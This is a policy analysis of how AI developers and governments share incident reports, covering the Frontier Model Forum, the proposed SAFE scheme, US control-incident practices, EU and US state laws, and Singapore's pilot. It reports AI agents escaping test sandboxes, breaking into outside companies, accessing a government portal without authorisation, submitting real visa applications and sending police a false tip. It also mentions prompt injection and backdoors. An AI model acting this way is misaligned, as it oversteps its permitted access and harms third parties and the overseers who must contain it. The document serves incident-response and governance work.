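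## How developers pass incident information to one another: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

AI developers have one working arrangement for warning one another in private, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for companies that build the most advanced models. In August 2026, another group of companies proposed a second, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would also admit suppliers, researchers and companies that only use AI.

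All four laboratories in the Irregular case belong to the Forum, so they could have used its channel when Anthropic found the first incidents in July. But OpenAI and Google say they heard about the problem from Irregular. It is not publicly known whether any of the four used the channel.

### What the Forum's members share

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) gives the fullest public description of the agreement. Anything a member shares must fall into one of three categories. The last column of the table gives cases that might fit them.

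| Category | What it covers | A case that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Faults that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as poisoned data or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) | Altered training data from a supplier that several laboratories use |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is attacking and how | The LiteLLM malware, if the stolen passwords gave access to a model |
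| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously | Claude's break-ins at real companies |

An open internet connection at an outside evaluator does not fit any of these categories very well. It is not a flaw in a model, and nobody was attacking the models. Anthropic could have reported what Claude did with the connection as a capability of concern. But the other laboratories mainly needed to know which exercises had been connected to the internet and when, and that has little to do with any model's abilities.

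The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security: detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, designing evaluations, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The last use covers most of an applicability review, including a retrospective search. None of the nine obviously allows a recipient to pass a warning on. For example, a laboratory that learned of a fault from a competitor might want to tell the toy makers that rent its own model.

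The Forum argues that limiting the scope to a short list of serious risks brings together the technical teams that work on them, gives those teams information they can use, and makes companies more likely to keep taking part. That seems reasonable for a first agreement between six competitors, but the narrow scope leaves out ordinary product failures. For example, a teddy bear that discusses sex with a child would probably not count as large-scale harm, even if many toys ran on the same model.

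### Evidence from the first year

The Forum claims that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped to develop practical resources against misuse. The brief gives no example of an improvement and no count of reports.

One published result of cooperation is a method for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against cyber misuse. Amazon contributed to it, and in comments published by the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's head of public affairs credited security experts across the member companies. A shared scale could help a recipient decide which reports to read first. But the method is evidence only that the members can write a document together, not that a warning from one of them led another to fix something.

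The channel has to be private to work. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that the channel is separate from what the Forum publishes. Outsiders currently have to rely on the Forum's own assurances, but it could publish how many reports members have sent and how many led to a change without describing any of them.

The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed the agreement. In May the Forum planned to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments, but in September the latest news on its website was still a progress update from February. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three Forum members want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is unclear whether that body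 would handle incident reports.

### What SAFE would require

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, the kind of incident that SAFE would cover. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. The foundation published the SAFE draft for comment on August 4, when the alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft.

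The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could attend as observers without control. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- An AI system gets into another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation.
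- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable," and members would have to report an event even if the model believed it was in a simulation. All four of Anthropic's hacking incidents would therefore have been reportable. So would Google's, even though Gemini stopped after breaking in and Google thought its safety checks had worked.

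These rules cover harm done by AI systems, so they probably would not cover a breach by human attackers, such as the one at Mercor, even though several laboratories needed to know about it. SAFE is about security, so it would not cover an unsuitable toy either, and a toy maker would learn nothing about the Kumma bear from either scheme.

Members would have to preserve prompts, records of each step an agent took, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. An applicability review needs much of the same information. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it has a view of everything the agent does. The comparison works only if the harness keeps such a record. At Irregular, the logs recorded the break-ins, but nobody noticed them for months.

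SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend shared safeguards. Its reviews would cover the whole system around a model, including monitoring, human operators and supply chain dependencies, so it would be better suited than the Forum to handling a fault in a test environment. SAFE might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. Reusable tests could be especially useful to companies that have no access to the original report. After the Irregular case, for example, a test could check whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet, and any evaluator could run it without knowing whose model was involved.

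Software companies already have a system for disclosing vulnerabilities, but it depends on identifying a faulty version of the software. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, argues that this system does not suit agents. When a model uses access it should not have had, there is often no patch to issue or identifier to publish.

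In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the Alliance's current request for comments, and no revised or adopted version seems to have followed.

Membership is a larger problem. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. These are the four laboratories with incidents at Irregular. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, answered doubts about the alliance by citing its size and the hundreds of companies waiting for approval. But adding more software companies would not make up for the absence of the laboratories whose models broke out.

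Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance. They could share general lessons from one group with the other, but the Forum's limits on use would probably prevent them from simply forwarding a report.

### Would a warning have reached Irregular's other customers?

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and told Irregular on Monday, July 27. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday, July 29. To be useful here, an information-sharing scheme would have had to warn OpenAI in less than five days or reach customers that Irregular did not warn.

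Through the Forum, Anthropic could have told OpenAI, Google and Meta on July 24. The published description gives no deadline and doesn't indicate that Anthropic would have had to tell them. Irregular's customers outside the Forum would have heard nothing. Irregular could not have used the channel either, because the Forum requires members to show evidence that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to its *Membership* page.

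SAFE did not exist yet, and Anthropic is not a member of the alliance. The table shows the dates that would have applied if SAFE had existed, Anthropic had been a member, and the deadlines had run from July 24.

| Step in the draft | Deadline | What Anthropic did without SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | Notified the three companies and Irregular on July 27 |
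| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days: July 30 | Published its account on July 30 |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days: August 23 | The same account |
| Report on the fixes | 90 days: October 22 | Published further findings on August 31 and September 9 |

The confidential report would have been due the day after OpenAI heard from Irregular, and SAFE would then have needed time to analyse it and work out whom to tell. Other customers of the same evaluator should have heard at once if they count as "affected organisations", as the companies that Claude broke into certainly do. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a separate 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data, but an open test environment does not necessarily expose anyone's data.

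Irregular's membership would have mattered more than Anthropic's. As a member, Irregular would have had its own duty to notify others once it knew about the problem on July 27, and it had the customer list. Its private notices seem to have met that standard. SAFE could have added a check on whether Irregular had also warned customers whose environments were open but whose models had stayed inside them. Such a case is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but the accounts of the draft do not show whether it is one of the near misses members would have to report.

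Including suppliers also makes a scheme less dependent on how many of their customers join. Suppose an evaluator has ten customers and five of them belong to a scheme that passes warnings only between members. One customer, chosen at random, finds a fault. The chance that it belongs to the scheme, and that a particular other customer does too, is

5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 0.22.

So a given customer would receive the warning about 22 per cent of the time, even though half of the customers had joined. If the scheme also warned affected companies that were not members, only the finder would have to belong, and the figure would rise to 50 per cent. If the finder told the evaluator directly, as Anthropic did, and the evaluator had a duty to warn all its customers, the warning would reach everyone. (The numbers are invented.)

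SAFE might have made the clearest difference in Google's case. Under a 30-day deadline, Google would have published an account in late August, about three weeks before it confirmed the incident. However, Google might have argued that publication was not appropriate, since the draft allows exceptions for security, legal and investigative reasons.

No scheme could have helped before July, because nobody had yet noticed the open connection.

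### Publication

A public account reaches companies that don't belong to any scheme, including other evaluators and small developers. It can also work quickly, as when Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI published its disclosure about Hugging Face. Neither private scheme has as good a public example.

But the company that had the incident usually decides when to publish and how much to disclose. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a retrospective search begun after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox.

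The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceding that the company should have been much faster. He said OpenAI now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a time limit. Waiting for confidence could still mean a long delay. The search covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, and a careful reviewer could spend weeks becoming confident about one case. A deadline works better if it runs from the first credible sign of an incident, as long as the company can mark its early findings as uncertain.

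For incidents found in that search, OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. If they decline to be named, it publishes a general account of what it found and what it did. This is fair to the victims, and other developers rarely need their names. But those developers need the model version, the tools the agent had and the safeguard that failed, which a general account can easily leave out. A company could remove the victim's name and keep the technical details, unless those details would identify the victim.

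### Reports from outsiders

People outside AI companies also find faults in models, but have trouble getting the information to everyone who needs it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to help. Its developers explain that AI companies often run several inboxes for different kinds of report, which collect different information and follow different rules on what the company may share. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead.

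A flaw found in one model often exists in others too. The person who found it must then report it separately to every affected developer. An outsider may not know which products use the affected model. For example, the consumer group that tested Kumma could report the bear to FoloToy and OpenAI, but it had no list of other toys running on GPT-4o.

The Forum's agreement should partly solve this problem for its members, because it lists jailbreaks as an example of information to share. A researcher could report a jailbreak to Anthropic, and Anthropic could pass it to the other five members. If this happens routinely, researchers do not seem to know about it. The Forum could reduce the duplicate work by telling people who report a flaw which other companies have received it. Developers outside the Forum would still be left out, so a common form that sends one report to many companies would still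 be useful.

### Why companies hold back

The most serious obstacle is liability. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose potentially damaging details. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short unsigned commentary, compares this with the NASA-run aviation scheme that SAFE's designers took as a model, in which a pilot who files a qualifying report can avoid a penalty. SAFE's draft preserves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties, so a victim's lawyers could demand the records a company kept to help others learn.

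According to Axios, the alliance is counting on companies to take part anyway because the security industry already shares information about threats. Julien Soriano, a deputy head of security at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because he was speaking for one of the companies that drafted the proposal, a week after its publication, and the laboratories with the most to lose had not joined the alliance. The comparison is also imperfect, because a company that shares details of an attack is usually the victim, whereas under SAFE it would often be reporting that its own agent had attacked somebody else.

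The added legal risk may still be smaller than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published accounts of their models breaking into other companies, and many of the logs would exist whether or not a company joined SAFE. The new risk comes mainly from keeping the logs longer and from writing down a frank view of the cause, which McGregor warned companies about. SAFE could lower the risk by asking first about the conditions of the incident and the safeguard that failed, and leaving fault to the company's own investigation. A legal safe harbour would probably lower it more, but only legislators can provide one.

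Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that discuss their products in private may appear to be coordinating. The Forum says it built its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, and the nine permitted uses help by limiting the use of shared information to safety and security. A warning that a test environment has an open internet connection should raise few legal problems, but a discussion of when each company will release its next model would be much harder to defend, even if safety was the reason for it.

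The same arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets. A report about a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the recipient cannot forget this when it plans its own products. Weatherford acknowledged that some companies will ask whether sharing is good for business. SAFE proposes confidential reporting to a neutral body that no single vendor controls, so that rivals would see the lessons but not the raw reports. That body does not exist yet, and a laboratory may hesitate to send its prompts and agent records to a group that Nvidia started. For many faults, the laboratory would not need to send them. For example, the short notice that Irregular's customers needed contains no laboratory's secrets.

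The Forum also warns that a loose mandate can overwhelm members with reports that lack context or clear relevance, and it wants precise definitions of what companies must report to authorities. At nuclear plants, the volume of reports weakened the reporting programmes, which suggests that the Forum is right to worry. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. These views are compatible, since the Forum recommends voluntary channels for many near misses. SAFE could reduce the overload by analysing reports centrally. If forty companies reported the same kind of open connection, members would need only one finding and one test.

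Deadlines create a similar tension between speed and quality. The Forum objects to reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause. SAFE partly avoids this problem by asking for an initial report, a preliminary public report and a final update. The update matters because earlier accounts may need correcting, as Anthropic's July account did. Anthropic corrected it 47 days after identifying the incidents, which falls between the preliminary public report and the final update on SAFE's timetable.

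The Forum warns that companies will voluntarily share less if taking part in a private exchange exposes them to a legal duty to report. It told the NIST workshop in May that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. SAFE plans to invite government agencies as observers, which might help warnings reach organisations outside the scheme, but a company could reasonably ask whether telling SAFE also means telling its regulator. The draft would need to settle which reports observers can see, preferably before any company has an incident to report.

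## What governments ask developers to report and to pass on

Governments that regulate AI incidents mostly want developers to report them to an authority, and rarely require anyone to tell other developers whose systems may have the same fault. At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished incident reporting, a formal notification to a government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company deciding whether an outside incident applies to its own systems needs information sharing. A report to an authority helps that company only if the authority passes on the useful information.

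### The US practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

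The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The rules may be explicit or implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects no one outside. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

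In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Its model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model had departed from its assigned task, although nobody had hacked it and the department said its systems were never compromised.

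The definitions would probably sort the main cases of 2025 and 2026 as follows.

| Case | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Claude breaks into real companies during Irregular's tests | Control incident |
| Gemini agents probe Epoch AI's website for passwords | Control incident |
| An Irregular customer's environment is open, but its model stays inside | Near miss |
| A malicious email makes Microsoft's assistant reveal data (EchoLeak) | Neither, because an attacker gave the instructions |
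| Attackers put malware in LiteLLM and get into Mercor | Neither, because people carried out the attack |
| The Kumma bear talks about sex | Probably neither, because the toy only talked |

The third row is the most useful to other developers because the near-miss definition covers customers whose models never used the open connection.

The term "significant" is more open to dispute. The agencies list severity scores as future work and, for now, tell each organisation to set its own. So Anthropic could rate the false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police as too minor to be significant, and the police could reasonably disagree.

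### Cases caused by an attacker

The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker prompted it. Their examples are prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material the agent reads, and a model with a planted backdoor. They do not count such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

The exclusion makes sense. If an agent followed a stranger's instructions, the developer has to find out how those instructions reached the agent and why it trusted them. If nobody told the agent to misbehave, the developer has to look at the task, the training and the environment. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also argues that different causes may call for different investigations, even when the visible result looks the same.

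But other developers may share the weakness in both cases. If two companies use the same harness with the same missing filter, the second needs to know about EchoLeak as much as about an open connection. It would not hear about EchoLeak if it followed only reports of control incidents. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting may cover such cases, but it was built around attacks on software and may not record which model or system prompt was involved.

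Making the distinction also requires knowing something about the cause. When an agent starts sending private files to a strange address, its operator may need days to find out whether a hidden command was responsible. It would be sensible to report the event early and correct the classification later.

MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision of its main incident response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. If both parts use the same fields for the model, harness and tools, a company could search both sets of reports for components it also uses.

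### Similar agents and the value chain

None of the ten practices specifically covers reviewing another company's incidents. The closest advice applies after a developer has had its own incident. The National Law Review's account of the later practices lists investigating similar agents "for involvement or parallel control failures" and pausing them.

A developer has to decide what "similar" means, and a shared model name is a poor guide. Anthropic's January incident involved an older Claude model than the three incidents it found in July, but it involved the same supplier's exercises and the same kind of open connection. A search limited to agents running the July models would have missed it. It is better to start with every agent that depends on the safeguard that failed, then check agents that run on the same or a related model.

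The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. Anthropic's wide search, which came before this advice, relied on Claude to review Claude, so both could have missed the same problems. A laboratory may hesitate to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, but it could run a downloadable model on its own machines.

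The most relevant advice on passing on lessons is to share them "across the value chain", which includes model developers, evaluation firms and infrastructure providers. In July, Anthropic warned Irregular and Irregular warned OpenAI, which is an example of such sharing. This route works when the two developers share a supplier that is willing to pass the warning on.

Passing incident information along the value chain works less well for developers that share only a method. If two laboratories both reward their models for finishing a task by any means, they may have no supplier in common, and neither is part of the other's value chain. One would learn of the other's incident only through a public account or a scheme between competitors. Small downstream developers could also miss the warning if a laboratory tells its evaluator and its cloud provider but not the thousands of companies that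 rent the model.

The agencies also advise organisations to create a channel for reports of control incidents, including information from affected third parties. This is a modest step, but people need a place to send warnings. When OpenAI notified the Australian government about its agent's break-in, it sent the notice to a public mailbox.

Independent auditors, which the agencies encourage developers to use, could also pass on lessons. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. But sharing a few auditors can help lessons spread. METR has worked on incidents at both laboratories, so it may recognise a fault at one that it first saw at the other.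 Whether it could disclose this would depend on its agreements with them.

### What the agencies do with the reports

The agencies ask developers to make any report that the law requires, and then to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The two agencies could then notice when several laboratories have had the same failure, a pattern that no single laboratory can see.

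Other developers benefit from an incident report only if the agencies pass the information on. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the May workshop and listed information sharing as an area for future work, along with the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk adds that NIST plans a "community of interest" to exchange lessons learned and a task group for organisations that build and test capable agents to discuss their responses. The road map has no deadlines, so developers cannot yet rely on either agency for a warning.

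The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time.

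His best argument is that victims could have lost their logs before they knew to save them. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI told Australia about the break-in 84 days after it happened, so a victim with ordinary settings would have had six days to save its evidence. A security firm benefits when companies worry about this, but the calculation is correct, and it also applies to developers that need to search their own records after someone else's incident. His comparison with Google's four months is less convincing, because that was the wait for a public confirmation and Google told its victims separately.

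The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and advises companies to check that their vendor contracts are consistent with the practices on notice, cooperation and confidentiality. Contracts may affect shared suppliers more than the practices do directly, because a laboratory can use one to require its evaluator to report every near miss, and can adopt the agencies' definition instead of negotiating its own.

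### How much public accounts contain

The last practice is to tell the public, and The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want this to happen "as early as feasible" where appropriate. Current disclosures fall well short. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results:

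- The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.
- 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, or about 14 of the 59.
- 12 per cent gave the exact model and version, or about 7.

So in most cases, a reader could not match the incident to a version in their component inventory. Seventy days is also more than twice the 30 days that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs by default in 2025. A customer that depended on those records would usually have heard about the incident after Anthropic had deleted them.

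Manifold's figures cover only incidents that became public, and nobody knows the total. The Mitiga co-founder says there have probably been more than 80 since July. Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. These counts cover different periods and probably different kinds of event. A shared definition would at least make them comparable.

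### The laws in the EU, California and New York

The laws require reports, but the reports go to different authorities and mostly stay there.

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing as a matter of routine |
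| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An annual summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual reports |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, so it must still report under the Act but is not bound by the Code's deadlines.

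Signatories also agree to look for serious incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for downstream developers and users to contact them. They are mainly looking for harm involving their own models. If a talking toy ran on a signatory's model, for example, the signatory would be expected to notice a consumer group's report about the toy. Together with the Code's clauses on "similar models", these commitments come closer to an applicability review than anything in American law, but they do not oblige signatories to tell competitors what they find.

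It is less clear how the duty applies to the summer's incidents. The Act excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, while the Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

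Article 53 comes closer to getting information to a company with the same exposure. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation that lets them understand its "capabilities and limitations", and keep it up to date. If a provider discovers that its model becomes unsafe after ten minutes of conversation with a child, that is surely a limitation, and a toy maker could argue that the provider has to add it to the documentation.

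One weakness in this argument is that the Act's list of minimum contents, which includes the model's permitted uses, size, inputs and training data, does not mention incidents. Another is that updating a document is not the same as sending a warning, because customers who have already read it may not open it again. Still, the duty already applies, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025, such as the GPT-4o in the Kumma bear, have until August 2027 to comply.

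Article 25 requires a company that makes a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or credit decisions, to have a written agreement with the firms that supply its tools, services and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the company needs to meet its own obligations. A careful company could have the agreement require prompt notice of incidents.

The article would have made little difference in the 2026 cases. Irregular was testing general-purpose models, which are not high-risk systems in themselves. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the supplier of a library like LiteLLM would usually be exempt. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

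California's threshold is the highest. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
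- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour

GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. The first three kinds of incident require serious harm, and nobody died or was hurt. The fourth could cover agents that escape a sandbox, but only if they deceived OpenAI and the catastrophic risk had materially grown. The same reasoning would probably exclude all of the break-ins during Irregular's tests, and a law that covers only events in which someone was hurt would also have excluded Davis-Besse.

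If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's first three incidents, which Anthropic identified on July 24, the company's report would have been due by August 8. Irregular had already warned OpenAI ten days earlier, and both OpenAI and Meta had gone public. Other evaluation firms might have found something in the state's annual summary, which must omit names and combine cases. Such a summary can show that sandbox failures are common, but it would hardly help a reader decide which of last year's transcripts to search.

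California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a customer or a victim could contact the state without waiting for the developer. Their reports are subject to the same threshold as the developer's.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but its 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to decide could still report on time. The legislature modelled the final version of the law largely on California's, so the shorter deadline will not help much with incidents that fall below the reporting threshold.

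### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues in its brief that future incidents could reveal serious safety failures and no one would be required to report them or share what investigators learn. It says the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. Each of its recommendations addresses a gap that one of the recent cases exposed.

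| GovAI's recommendation | A gap it would address |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Models used configuration mistakes in Anthropic's own sandboxes without compromising anything outside |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies in Irregular's tests all happened during evaluations |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR's investigation of Anthropic depends on Anthropic's agreement |
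| Require more reliable identification of agents | Epoch AI had to take Trajectory Labs' word for which model attacked its site |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Logs may expire before a report arrives |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | SAFE offers no formal legal protection |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and make sure lessons are shared across the industry | Evaluation firms with no connection to Irregular received no private warning |

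Only the last recommendation would give information to another developer. The first six would give authorities more reports and better evidence, which is useful, but a government could adopt all six and Irregular's competitors would still be as uninformed as they were in July.

Near misses are the hardest to handle. The Forum's worry about overload counts against a broad duty to report them, but GovAI is right that existing thresholds exclude valuable cases. Operators could report near misses on a short form, stating which safeguard failed and how they found out, with a full investigation only for serious cases. Several forms about open test environments would justify a warning to every evaluator in the country.

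Better identification of agents would help a company answer the first question in an applicability review, which is whether it has the part that failed. If a website's owner could tell which company's model had attacked the site, the model's provider could check its records, and other customers running the same version could test their own products.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

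After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and there assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for laboratories to alert federal officials. The three agencies published their voluntary practices the day after the meeting.

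For a short time, developers therefore faced a firm demand with no process for meeting it, while the detailed practices were voluntary. The two also differ in scope. Hoefer describes the task force as looking at incidents broadly, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it would cover cases caused by attackers that the agencies exclude from control incidents.

The demand addresses only part of the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police and told the police in early October, so reporting it immediately on discovery would have saved only the last few days. A rule that applies only after discovery also leaves companies with a reason not to look. Governments could weaken that incentive by requiring regular searches, or by asking in each report when the incident happened and when and how the company found it.

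These reports go to federal officials, and other developers would learn of an incident only if those officials told them. Choosing a defence official to receive them might make sharing harder if the department classifies some of what it receives. But a central office could warn several laboratories within hours, without the legal worries that competitors have about talking to one another. Congress is considering a narrower duty for defence suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

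### Singapore's proposed pilot

On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries and other parties set up a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting that the leaders of Finland and Norway hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. His reason was that the lessons "should not be confined to one country or one company", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

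It is therefore the only one of these government initiatives that starts by passing information on. Wong wants participants to agree first on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. He argued against starting with an elaborate international body. A pilot would show the practical difficulties and let participants build confidence before considering anything larger.

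He also wants reports from the governments and businesses that use leading models. Most information about the safety of these models now comes from their developers, but users also encounter serious failures and near misses, which existing reporting duties may not cover. A hospital in one country and a bank in another could be having the same problem with the same model, and neither would currently have an obvious place to learn about the other's experience.

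How useful the pilot is to developers will depend on which fields the reports include. Eurasia Review proposes that near-miss reports record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. A developer could use these details to decide what to look for in its old transcripts. To find out whether it has the affected component, it would also need the model version, the tools and the name of any shared supplier. A government may be reluctant to send that information abroad if it identifies one of the country's own companies.

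Wong's wording could include companies as well as countries. Companies would need to take part because a ministry that receives a warning about a particular sandbox setting cannot check that setting on a laboratory's machines and may not know which laboratories use it.
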